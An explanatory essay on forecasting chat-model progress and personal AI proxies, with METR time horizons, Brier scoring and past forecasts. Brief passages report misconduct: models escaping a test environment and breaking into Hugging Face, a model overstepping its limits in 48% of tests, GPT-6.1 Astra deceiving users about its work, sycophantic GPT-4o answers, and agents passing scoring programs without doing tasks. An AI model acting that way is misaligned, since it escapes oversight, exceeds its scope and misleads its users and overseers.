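# Forecasting the next generations of chat models and whether they will act as personal proxies for their users

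## What chat models and user proxies are

A chat model is a large language model (a program that produces text) that its developer has trained further to hold a conversation and follow instructions. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are the best-known families. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, these companies have released stronger models every few months. A new generation begins when a developer releases a model that replaces its earlier one as its strongest or default model.

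A user proxy is an AI system that speaks, chooses or acts for one particular person, the principal. In November 2023 Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, predicted that anyone online would soon have a personal assistant with "a rich understanding of your life". The journalist Casey Newton (2026) recalls this prediction in *OpenAI connects the Dots* and blames the delay since then on chatbots' short memories, inability to learn and lack of basic capabilities. Meta and OpenAI both released always-on personal agents in September 2026. Meta's Muse came first, and OpenAI's "dots" followed about three weeks later, as Wright (2026) reported in *With Dots, OpenAI Wants You to Stop Being Afraid*.

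A forecaster has to separate how capable chat models become in general from how well a system can stand in for one particular person.

### How developers make a chat model

Training begins with predicting the next word. The developer feeds a neural network a very large body of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The error is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that comes next in the text. A *p* of 0.5 gives an error of 0.69, and a *p* of 0.01 gives an error of 4.6. An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it may well continue a question with more questions instead of an answer.

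Developers train chat models on human preferences. Raters compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer a score *r*. In the usual formulation, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)). The developer then adjusts the chat model to give answers that score highly. A single reward model normally serves all users, so if most raters like short answers, the chat model shifts towards short answers for everyone.

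There may also be very few raters. In *Personalisation within bounds*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) cited one project in which five contractors supplied half the data and another in which roughly 20 workers supplied 80%. They called this a "tyranny of the crowdworker" and expected developers to move on to models that learn from each user's own feedback. Approval is also an imperfect guide to quality. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model's answers had become overly agreeable (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*).

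The third kind of training uses tasks with checkable answers, such as a mathematics problem with a known result or code that must pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts, a program marks them, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Because no person has to judge each attempt, developers can run this training on a very large scale. It has produced much of the progress in "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

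Ordinary use does not change a model's weights after training. The model works from what it learned in training and from the text in its context window, which is the text it can consider at one time. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model in December 2026, has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, according to the software directory TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*. That is more than 700,000 English words. A fact about the user that is outside the window affects the answer only if the surrounding system has stored it and puts it back. This stored information about a user is the system's memory.

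Tools are functions that the model can call, such as a web search, a calendar or an email account. With tools, a chat model can become an agent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that perform actions, observe the effects and use that feedback to adapt what they do next. It describes an agentic language model as a model plus a "harness", the ordinary computer code around it. For example, when a user asks for a reply to an invitation, the harness passes the message to the model, which outputs a request to read the calendar. The harness reads the calendar, adds the entries to the context window and calls the model again. This loop runs until the reply is sent or the model outputs a question for the user.

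### From ChatGPT to GPT-6.2

OpenAI's releases show the succession most completely. The table leaves out many smaller ones.

| Release | Date | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with GPT-3.5 | 30 November 2022 | Conversation in text |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | Better answers; later a version that reads images |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | Longer context (128,000 tokens) |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | Text, images and voice in one model |
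| o1 | 12 September 2024 (preview) | Step-by-step reasoning before the answer |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | Reasoning together with tools and memory |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | One default system that switches between quick and long reasoning |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | Project-length coding across several context windows |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | Built-in computer use; a plan the user can correct midway |
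| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Long unattended work across a user's apps, through dots |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | Better results on professional tasks at lower cost |

Other developers have moved at a similar pace. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of one underlying model, on 9 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the model took 30 hours in pre-release testing to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. The programmer Simon Willison says coding agents became reliable enough for daily work in November 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 were new. In *The October inflection point for vibe game development* (2026), he adds a second such point, for computer games, a year later.

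Version numbers are a poor measure of how much chat models improve. According to OpenAI figures reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost. Early testers nevertheless complained that the model got stuck in unproductive loops and abandoned assignments too soon. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it had made substantial changes in the last three or four days before the launch, which some reviewers had probably missed.

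The products around the models also changed. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025, could complete tasks on its own computer, but the user had to set each task. A dot also has its own computer, connects to more than 4,000 apps and keeps working after the user closes the chat.

### Delegates and user-avatar models

There are two rather different ways to act for a person. A delegate keeps its own assistant character and carries out the person's instructions. A user-avatar model answers and chooses as the person would. (The word "avatar" does not refer here to an animated face.)

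Suppose a friend invites Nina to dinner on Thursday. Nina tells her delegate to decline, and it writes to the friend as her assistant, saying that she can't come, thanks him for the invitation and would like to find another evening. Nina's user-avatar model gets no instruction, so it has to predict whether she would go. If it predicts that she wouldn't, it writes the refusal in the first person, with her usual brevity, her joke about his cooking and whatever excuse she tends to give.

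The delegate and the user-avatar model fail in different ways. The delegate fails if, for example, it names the wrong day or passes on a reason Nina wanted to keep private, and she can check its work against what she asked for. The user-avatar model can write a flawless message and still fail by declining an invitation Nina would have accepted, so checking it requires knowing what she would have chosen herself. Even a perfect imitation may serve her badly. If Nina turns down most invitations when she is tired and regrets it at the weekend, an accurate copy will turn them down too, whereas a good delegate might remind her that she regretted it last time. The friend knows that an assistant wrote the delegate's message, but he may not know who wrote the user-avatar model's message.

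Current products are mostly delegates, though their makers advertise some of the qualities of an avatar. A dot has its own name and cartoon body, but the Japanese version of OpenAI's launch page, *dots のご紹介* (2026), has a heading that translates roughly as "dots that become your other self". On the same page, OpenAI promises work that looks as if the user had finished it personally, and says that a dot will learn the user's preferences and way of thinking.

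Newton's trial was similar to the dinner case. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports that his dot, which he named Kicker, declined a radio show's request because it clashed with his schedule. If Nina's Thursday is free, the system can't decide from her calendar alone and needs to know something about Nina herself.

### How far a proxy may go

Delegates and user-avatar models can both have more or less freedom. Five delegation levels cover the range.

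| Delegation level | What happens to the invitation |
|---|---|
| Advise | The proxy points out Nina's early flight on Friday and suggests declining |
| Draft | It writes a refusal and leaves it unsent |
| Act after approval | It shows her the refusal and sends it once she agrees |
| Act within set limits | It declines without asking, under her rule against dinners before a flight |
| Act on its own reading of her wishes | It concludes that she would rather stay at home, and declines |

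A proxy's level is separate from its kind. If a user-avatar model only drafts, Nina still controls every word, but a delegate at the highest level may commit her to things she has never thought about.

One product usually works at several levels, depending on what is at stake. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes an OpenAI demonstration in which a dot notices that its user is working through dinner, checks the calendar and advises the user by suggesting two deliveries with prices. After the user picks one, the dot prepares the order and waits for approval. When a dot does background research on its own initiative, it has read-only tools. Users can also write rules that require approval or block particular actions, and password changes are always left to the user.

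Payments have a similar check. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet in November 2026, and *Mga note ng pag-release*, the Filipino edition of its release notes, explains that the user reviews the merchant, items, total and card, then authorises the purchase by face or fingerprint. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives a similar example for refunds, in which the dot notices that a television the user bought is now $300 cheaper, looks up the shop's policy and starts a request once the user approves.

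So in most of OpenAI's own examples involving money, the proxy goes no further than acting after the user approves. The highest level is the hardest to justify, because the user has said nothing that defines what the proxy may do.

### What a proxy needs

To decline Nina's dinner well, a system needs competence, knowledge of Nina, permission to act and loyalty to her.

Competence is the ability to do the job at all, which means finding the message, reading the calendar correctly, writing a polite reply and sending it to the right person. Benchmarks for chat models mostly measure competence.

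Knowledge of the person is harder to define. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, a survey by Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), separates explicit preferences, which users state, from implicit ones, which a system infers from behaviour. It also separates behavioural preferences, such as tone, from topical ones, which concern what a person cares about in a given situation. "No dinners before a flight" is explicit and topical. Nina's habit of never giving her reasons in writing is behavioural, and the system will probably have to infer it from old messages. In the survey's notation, an ordinary agent follows a policy π(*a* | *s*, *h*), the probability that it takes action *a* given the state of the world *s* (the invitation, the calendar) and its own internal state *h* (what it has gathered so far). A personalised agent's policy, π(*a* | *s*, *h*, *p*), also depends on the user's preferences,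 *p*. In practice the agent has only an estimate of *p*, built from data about that user.

A user's permission determines what a proxy may do with its competence and knowledge. In September 2025, OpenAI added a rule to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, that an agent should stay within a scope of autonomy the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to. The rule also covers subgoals and costs. In 2026, OpenAI's models exceeded such limits when they escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test based on the incident to measure whether a model oversteps its limits when a task is hard or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards of normal use, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

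Loyalty means that the proxy pursues the principal's interests when they conflict with someone else's. Economists study this as the principal-agent problem, in which a principal hands a task to an agent whose interests differ from hers and whose work she can't fully observe. An estate agent on a 2% commission earns only $200 more by holding out for another $10,000 on a client's house, so he may prefer a quick sale and tell the client that the market is weak. The client knows less about the market and can't easily tell whether he is right. She can tie the agent's pay to her own interests, watch him more closely or limit what he may decide alone, but each remedy has drawbacks, and checking everything could take as much work as selling the house herself. Newton estimated that Kicker did about two hours of work for roughly 15 minutes of his own effort, and closer checking would soon cancel that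 gain.

An AI proxy also involves another party, the company that trains and runs it. Meta plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions, which gives Meta a stake in whether Nina books a restaurant. The 2025 Model Spec ranked a user's instructions below those of OpenAI and of the business that builds a product on the model. This ranking is justified because it stops users from switching off safety rules, but it means that the principal isn't the only one giving orders. She also can't rely on the proxy's own reports. In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, the intended successor to GPT-6 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done.

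### Why two forecasts are needed

A stronger generation improves the policy π for everybody at once, but it doesn't supply *p*. If Nina and her neighbour get the same dinner invitation for the same free evening, a model that has no information about either of them has no basis for treating them differently, however well it reasons. Ordinary training does little to provide that information. Public text contains almost nothing about most people, and preference training moves the model towards what raters like on the whole. Mathematics and programming offer plenty of tasks with checkable answers, but only Nina can check a prediction of whether she would have gone to dinner.

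A reasonable objection is that a better model may infer more about Nina from the same twenty emails, and a longer context window has room for twenty thousand. Some of the obstacles Newton lists, especially short memory, were technical, and later generations have eased them. Progress in competence therefore does help a model know Nina, provided that the data exist and she hands them over. It can also help with permission, if GPT-6 Astra's result on OpenAI's test holds up in ordinary use. But OpenAI had to measure that separately, and GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that a newer model can be less trustworthy than the one it was meant to replace. Better reasoning will not decide how much freedom Nina grants or whose interests the company builds into the product.

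Two forecasts are therefore needed. One is of general capability, such as the length of task that the best models will complete by a given date. The other is of whether a system will predict and serve a particular person well enough, and with enough freedom, to act as that person's proxy. A proxy must be competent and also meet three other conditions, so the probability of a working proxy can't be higher than the probability of sufficient competence. Someone who gives a 90% chance that models will be competent enough by some date, and a 40% chance that the other three conditions will hold if they are, should put the chance of a working proxy at 36%.

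## Writing a forecast that can be scored

The claim "Chatbots will become our proxies" is hard to prove wrong. If a few thousand enthusiasts let agents book their flights in 2028, a believer can count that as success, and a sceptic can reply that nearly everyone else still books their own. To make the claim testable, a forecaster has to name a date, a threshold and a source for judging the outcome, and write down in advance how to interpret that source if something unexpected happens. These rules are called resolution criteria. Writing them is most of the work, because sources change their methods, publish late or disappear.

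### The Brier score

If the criteria are clear, anyone can score a probability afterwards. The Brier score is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 0.5 to every question always scores 0.25.

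Because the error is squared, a forecaster gets her best (lowest) expected score by reporting the probability she believes. If she thinks an event has a 70% chance and says 0.7, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she says 0.9 to sound more decisive, it is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is no better than answering 0.5. A single score is weak evidence of skill, since a 70% forecast should fail three times in ten. Judging a forecaster requires an average over many questions, and comparing two forecasters is fair only if both answered the same ones.

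### Three questions for the end of 2028

The questions below cover general capability, likeness to a particular person, and use. The first uses the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, at which METR predicts the model will succeed with a stated probability, usually 50%.

| Question | Source | Void if |
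|---|---|---|
| Will a model released by 31 December 2028 have a 50% time horizon of at least 2,000 hours? | METR's headline estimate on 31 March 2029 | METR has stopped reporting horizons and gives no lower bound above 2,000 hours |
| Will a model released by then reach at least half of the highest individual fidelity that people's own consistency allows? | A published test with public code, on new answers to the Twin-2K-500 questions, by 31 March 2029 | Nobody publishes such a test |
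| Will at least 10% of US adults say that an AI agent bought, booked or sent something for them in the past month without their approving that act? | A national poll of at least 1,000 adults, taken between October and December 2028 | No pollster asks |

A good threshold is one that models might or might not reach. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. A horizon of 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, would be 50 times as long, or 5.6 doublings. The end of 2028 is about 28 months after GPT-6 Astra's release, so models will reach that threshold by then if the horizon doubles every five months or faster. Faisal puts the recent doubling time at 3.6 months, so models would still reach it if progress slowed somewhat, but not if it slowed much.

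METR's own practice makes the forecast harder to word. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks METR then had. METR also skips some models, can take a long time to publish a result, and in March 2026 corrected a mistake that had affected its figures. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR then added much longer tasks in November. Even so, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the capabilities relevant to AI R&D as getting harder to measure. The criteria therefore allow three months for publication. They also need a rule in case METR changes its tasks again. Manifold's prediction-market question *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in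 2026?* has a sensible rule, which counts a new set of tasks if it is a clear successor of comparable difficulty.

The criteria name METR's own estimate because other reasonable methods give different numbers. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to complete METR's tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported 2,000 hours could have come out as 870 or 4,600. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

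Voiding a question can also discard the cases in which a yes was most likely. For example, METR might stop reporting horizons because the best models finish every task it has. A statement that the horizon is "above 2,000 hours" should therefore count as a yes, even without an exact figure.

Individual fidelity is how well a model predicts how a person's answers differ from the average. Twin-2K-500 is a public dataset of about 2,000 Americans who each answered more than 500 questions, some of them twice. The repeated answers show how consistent people are. If people's differences from the average correlate at 0.7 between the two occasions, a model whose predictions correlate at 0.35 with those differences reaches half that level, which meets the threshold. Plain accuracy is a much worse measure because a model can score well without distinguishing between people. If 80% of people would accept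 a certain dinner invitation, a model that predicts "yes" for everyone is right 80% of the time. The test also needs new answers, because the existing ones have been online since 2025 and a model may have learned them in training.

The poll question needs the most careful wording. The 10% refers to all adults, including those who never use AI. If Nina has a standing rule against dinners before a flight and her agent declines one without asking her, that counts. A purchase she authorises in ChatGPT Wallet with her fingerprint doesn't count, and neither does a subscription that renews itself. The pollster has to explain these distinctions to people who may never have heard of an agent. Chance can also decide a close result. If the true share is 10%, a random sample of 1,000 adults will usually give a figure between 8% and 12%. The criteria use the published figure, or the average if several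 polls qualify.

### Base rates and conditional questions

A forecast naturally starts from a base rate, which is how often something has happened in similar cases or how fast it has usually grown, but the forecaster has to decide which cases are similar. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted what the longest 50% time horizon would be at the end of the year. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours. She raised her median to 24 hours because recent progress might have been faster than that trend, and put her 20th and 80th percentiles at about 15 and 40 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

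By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra thought her forecast was much too conservative. But the working week that Faisal reports for November is at the top of her range, although METR had changed its tasks by then. A doubling time of four months, applied to the five hours of the previous November, would have given about 50 hours by the end of 2026. Forecasting from the shorter stretch of history worked better this time, though nobody could have been sure of that in January.

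A conditional question is scored only if its condition comes true. For example, a forecaster might be asked, "If METR reports a horizon of 2,000 hours, will 10% of adults have agents that act without approval?" If she answers 30%, but 10% when the question is asked without the condition, the difference shows how closely she thinks use follows capability. The fidelity question is also conditional, because it has no answer unless someone runs the test.

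Two probabilities can be multiplied when the second is conditional on the first event, as with the 90% and 40% that gave a 36% chance of a working proxy. People often multiply probabilities that ignore whether the other events happen, which is correct only if the events are independent. Suppose a forecaster gives each of the three questions a 50% chance of a yes. Multiplying gives a 12.5% chance of three yeses. But her 50% might come from two equally likely futures, a fast one in which each question has an 80% chance and a slow one in which each has 20%. If the questions are independent within each future, the chance of three yeses is 0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.2³ = 26%, about twice as high.

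A longer time horizon could also make unapproved actions rarer, if very capable agents caused a scandal and a law then required approval for every purchase. Millions of people could let agents act for them even while individual fidelity stays low, because a delegate can follow Nina's rule about flights without predicting how she differs from her neighbours. The three questions are therefore not a sequence in which each step requires the one before.

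### Kokotajlo's forecast of 2021

*What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), posted on 6 August 2021, is the best-known forecast of chatbots from before ChatGPT. Its predictions for each year are conditional on those for earlier years. Kokotajlo described 2022 in detail, assumed that description was correct when predicting 2023, and continued in this way to 2026.

| Year | Prediction | What happened | Verdict |
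|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Developers fine-tune models to chat; the chatbots are fun but erratic | ChatGPT came out on 30 November | Right |
| 2022 | People dream of an assistant that obeys "Buy me a USB stick", but such apps aren't much use yet | ChatGPT agent arrived in July 2025 | Right |
| 2023 | Everyone says assistants are just around the corner; most of the new apps don't work | Bill Gates predicted personal assistants for everyone online that November | Right |
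| 2024 | Chatbots have already won most of their likely users, and growth slows | Use kept growing, to more than a billion people by 2026 | Wrong |
| 2024 | Models lose the thread on longer work and can't do most tasks reliably | Coding agents became reliable enough for daily work in late 2025 | Right |
| 2025 | Developers make models run for longer before they answer, and care less about size | Reasoning models and agents did this | Right |
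| 2025 | AI masters the board game Diplomacy, and the same methods then produce assistants | AI played Diplomacy well in 2022; agents came from training on code, mathematics and web research | Wrong |
| 2026 | Assistants finally work for serious economic tasks | Coding agents, Muse and dots | Right |
| 2026 | A custom "avatar" plays video games with its user and is also a friend | Assistants developed without this | Wrong |
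| 2026 | Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots regularly, mostly to get help | More than a billion do | Right, but low |
| 2026 | Chatbots speak of their pains and pleasures and call the status quo unjust | Companies gave their models differing personalities | Partly right |

Some of these predictions are easier to count as correct because they are vaguely worded. "The age of the AI assistant has finally dawned" fits 2026 well, and Kokotajlo counted it as a success in his interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. But the prediction includes no number, so it might have fit 2025 or 2027 as well. His estimate that the largest training run of 2024 would take about 5 × 10²⁵ operations was much easier to check.

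Kokotajlo got some things wrong. He told Collier that he hadn't thought about the cost of video games, which need a lot of image processing and would bring in little revenue. A model may well be capable of something that no company has a good reason to sell. He also expected far more AI propaganda than he can now find evidence of, and new chip factories sooner than they came. In *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), Scott Alexander wrote that "He got it all right" before listing several exceptions, but Alexander was by then helping Kokotajlo with his next forecast.

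*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) picks out 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and marks each one. The marking was done mostly by intuition and took about an hour. Seven of 9 predictions were right for 2022, 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024. After correcting a slip in the published totals, 19 were right, 9 were ambiguous or partly right, and 7 were wrong. The technical predictions did better than those about society. The end of 2028 is now about as far away as 2023 was for Kokotajlo when he wrote the forecast, so these marks suggest a base rate of around a half for detailed predictions at that distance. That rate may be too high, since people reread this forecast because it did so well.

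Kokotajlo gave no probabilities, so his forecast has no Brier score. The blog post *Forecasts for 2025* scores its author's own predictions, which also lacked probabilities, by treating each as 100% certain. Leaving out nine unclear cases, Kokotajlo was wrong on 7 of 26 predictions, which gives him a score of 0.27 under that rule, slightly worse than someone who always says 0.5. If he had given every prediction a probability of 75%, he would have scored 0.20. The rule is unfair to him, since he told Collier that he had never been confident of every detail, but it shows how much leaving out probabilities can worsen a good forecaster's score.

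His assistants are all delegates. They order toothpaste and check cover letters when someone tells them to, and he never predicts a model that answers as its user would. His success is therefore some reason to trust this kind of reasoning about delegates, but it gives us almost no evidence about user-avatar models.

### What "avatar" meant in 2024

kolmplex (2024), in *The Next ChatGPT Moment*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 6 January, predicted that within one to three years many people would have an interaction with an AI avatar that "feels authentically human". This would greatly strengthen the public's sense of what AI can do and how risky it is. The window closes on 6 January 2027.

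In *The Next ChatGPT Moment*, an avatar is a realistic computer-generated person who can hold a live conversation with speech and video. It needn't resemble the user, and a user-avatar model may have no face at all. So the prediction isn't about whether chat models will stand in for their users, and OpenAI's description of dots as an "other self" doesn't count in its favour. Kokotajlo's gaming companion of 2021 was an "avatar" in yet another sense.

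Even with the right definition, only parts of the forecast can be scored. kolmplex wrote that speech was already nearly good enough and that video would follow without any fundamental breakthrough. That looks right. Moore (2025), writing for a venture capital firm in April of that year, said in *AI Avatars Escape the Uncanny Valley* that AI had mastered realistic video and voices, though matching facial expressions and body language to the voice remained difficult. Whether "many people" have had such a conversation depends on what "many" means and who decides that it felt human. With a month to go, there is no obvious candidate for the predicted change in public opinion, which was supposed to be on the scale of the one after ChatGPT. The personal agents that made news in 2026 didn't depend on a lifelike face, and a dot has a cartoon body. A footnote also allows that the change might be more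 gradual than the one after ChatGPT, which makes it harder to show that the prediction failed.

A scorable version might read: "Before 6 January 2027, will a national poll find that at least 10% of US adults have had a live video conversation with a computer-generated person, and that at least half of those adults say they could have taken it for a human?" This is less exciting than the original, but people with different views of AI could agree on the answer.

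### How groups of forecasters have done

Surveys with fixed questions are easier to score than essays. In late 2024 and early 2025 the website AI Digest asked 421 people to predict AI progress by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI, a research institute, analysed the results. The table gives two starting values where OpenAI's o3 model raised the score while the survey was open.

| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
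|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60, then 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
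| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters did well on two benchmarks and fairly well on two more. Their revenue forecasts were far too low, even though half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. This was partly because they started from an outdated figure, when revenue at the end of 2024 was actually about $6.4 billion. But revenue also grew 4.8-fold over the next year, and many of the forecasters had assumed it would double or triple. Their forecasts of public concern were about three times too high.

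The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings in four areas. OpenAI raised them for cybersecurity, biological and similar weapons, and model autonomy, where the median forecasts had been 60%, 30% and 65%. The average Brier score for these three forecasts is 0.26, again slightly worse than always forecasting 50%, though three related questions are too few to judge anyone by. The fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI removed the category in April 2025.

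Individual forecasters can be much further off than a group's median. *2025 in AI predictions* lists one commentator who expected a score of 75% on the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam by the end of the year, but the best model reached only 37.2%. Kokotajlo took part in the AI Digest survey and did worst on RE-Bench, where he overestimated progress, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

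In 2026 the errors on time horizons were in the opposite direction, with forecasts that were too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey, held from 20 April to 11 May, in which people predicted the longest horizon at 80% reliability by the end of the year. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) 3.5, and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

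Of the three questions for 2028, the one about unapproved actions most resembles the questions about revenue and public concern, where the median forecast was wrong by a factor of two or three after only a year. A forecaster whose best guess is that 5% of adults will have an agent that takes unapproved actions should therefore treat anything from under 2% to 15% as plausible. That range includes the 10% threshold, so a probability of 0.02 or 0.98 would be far too confident.

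## Comparing successive models on one scale

A forecast of general capability needs a measure that works for GPT-4, GPT-6 Astra and models that don't exist yet, but few benchmarks stay useful that long.

### Why benchmarks fill up

A benchmark score can't go above 100%, so once the best models get nearly everything right, a much better successor gets almost the same score, and many of the remaining failures may come from faulty questions. SWE-bench Verified, at 80.9% by the end of 2025, had little room left. But on a new, harder benchmark, older models score close to zero whether they are slightly or far too weak for it. In April 2026 even METR's time-horizon chart was close to its limit, and Lee (2026) warned in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that it might soon be obsolete.

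The same gain in percentage points can also mean different amounts of improvement. A model that goes from 50% to 55% makes a tenth fewer errors, but one that goes from 94% to 99% makes five-sixths fewer. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis (2026) argues that claims such as "AI is improving exponentially" need an interval scale, on which each unit means the same improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same rise in temperature. Lewis thinks no such scale exists for AI capability, because we can measure only things related to capability, not capability itself.

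A more modest aim is to rank old and new models together, in steps that people can interpret. This requires that the tasks range from very easy to very hard and that successive generations attempt some of the same ones.

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* puts models on one scale by combining many benchmarks. It uses item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who took different exams. In a typical version, a model's expected score on a benchmark is 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))), where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose *a* is 1 for an easy and a hard benchmark, and the results of other models tested on both put their difficulties at 0 and 3. An old model that scores 88% on the easy benchmark then has a capability of 2, and a new model that scores 50%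 on the hard one has a capability of 3. The two models were never tested on the same benchmark, but the formula predicts that the old one would have scored 27% on the hard one.

The disadvantage is that the units mean nothing outside the index. If a model goes up by one unit, a reader can't tell what work it can now do.

### How METR computes a time horizon

METR uses human working time as its unit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, and METR has since enlarged its set of tasks twice.

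The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, such as implementing a function or training a classifier, and a program scores the result. METR pays skilled professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. People typically make about four attempts at each task. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if three people take one, two and four hours, the length is two hours. According to Fithian and his co-author Drew Nguyen, METR had no valid human times for 29% of the tasks in the version it used for most of 2026, and relied on an expert's estimate for those.

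An AI agent then attempts each task six times, with limits on time and tokens. METR's staff look for attempts that satisfied the scoring program without doing the work, and rescore them. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures:

*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*b*(log *h* − log *t*)))

Here *p* is the probability of success, *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* is the slope. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is 0.5. A computer searches for the values of *h* and *b* that make the model's results most probable.

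METR estimated a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. This example assumes a slope of 0.6 with logarithms to base 2. A task of 80 minutes is two halvings shorter than the horizon, so the exponent is −0.6 × 2 = −1.2, and the probability of success is 1/(1 + e^−1.2) = 77%. On a task of 1,280 minutes, two doublings longer than the horizon, it is 23%. On the same curve, the horizon for 80% reliability is 2.3 halvings shorter than 320 minutes, or just over an hour, and the horizon for 99% is about a minute and a half. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because an accurate one would require many more very short tasks and a single faulty task could change it greatly.

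The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long the AI works on them. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's success can also vary widely between tasks of similar length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance on every two-hour task, and much of the uncertainty is about which tasks it can do.

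### From GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

These are METR's estimates from the tasks it used between January and November 2026.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
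| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

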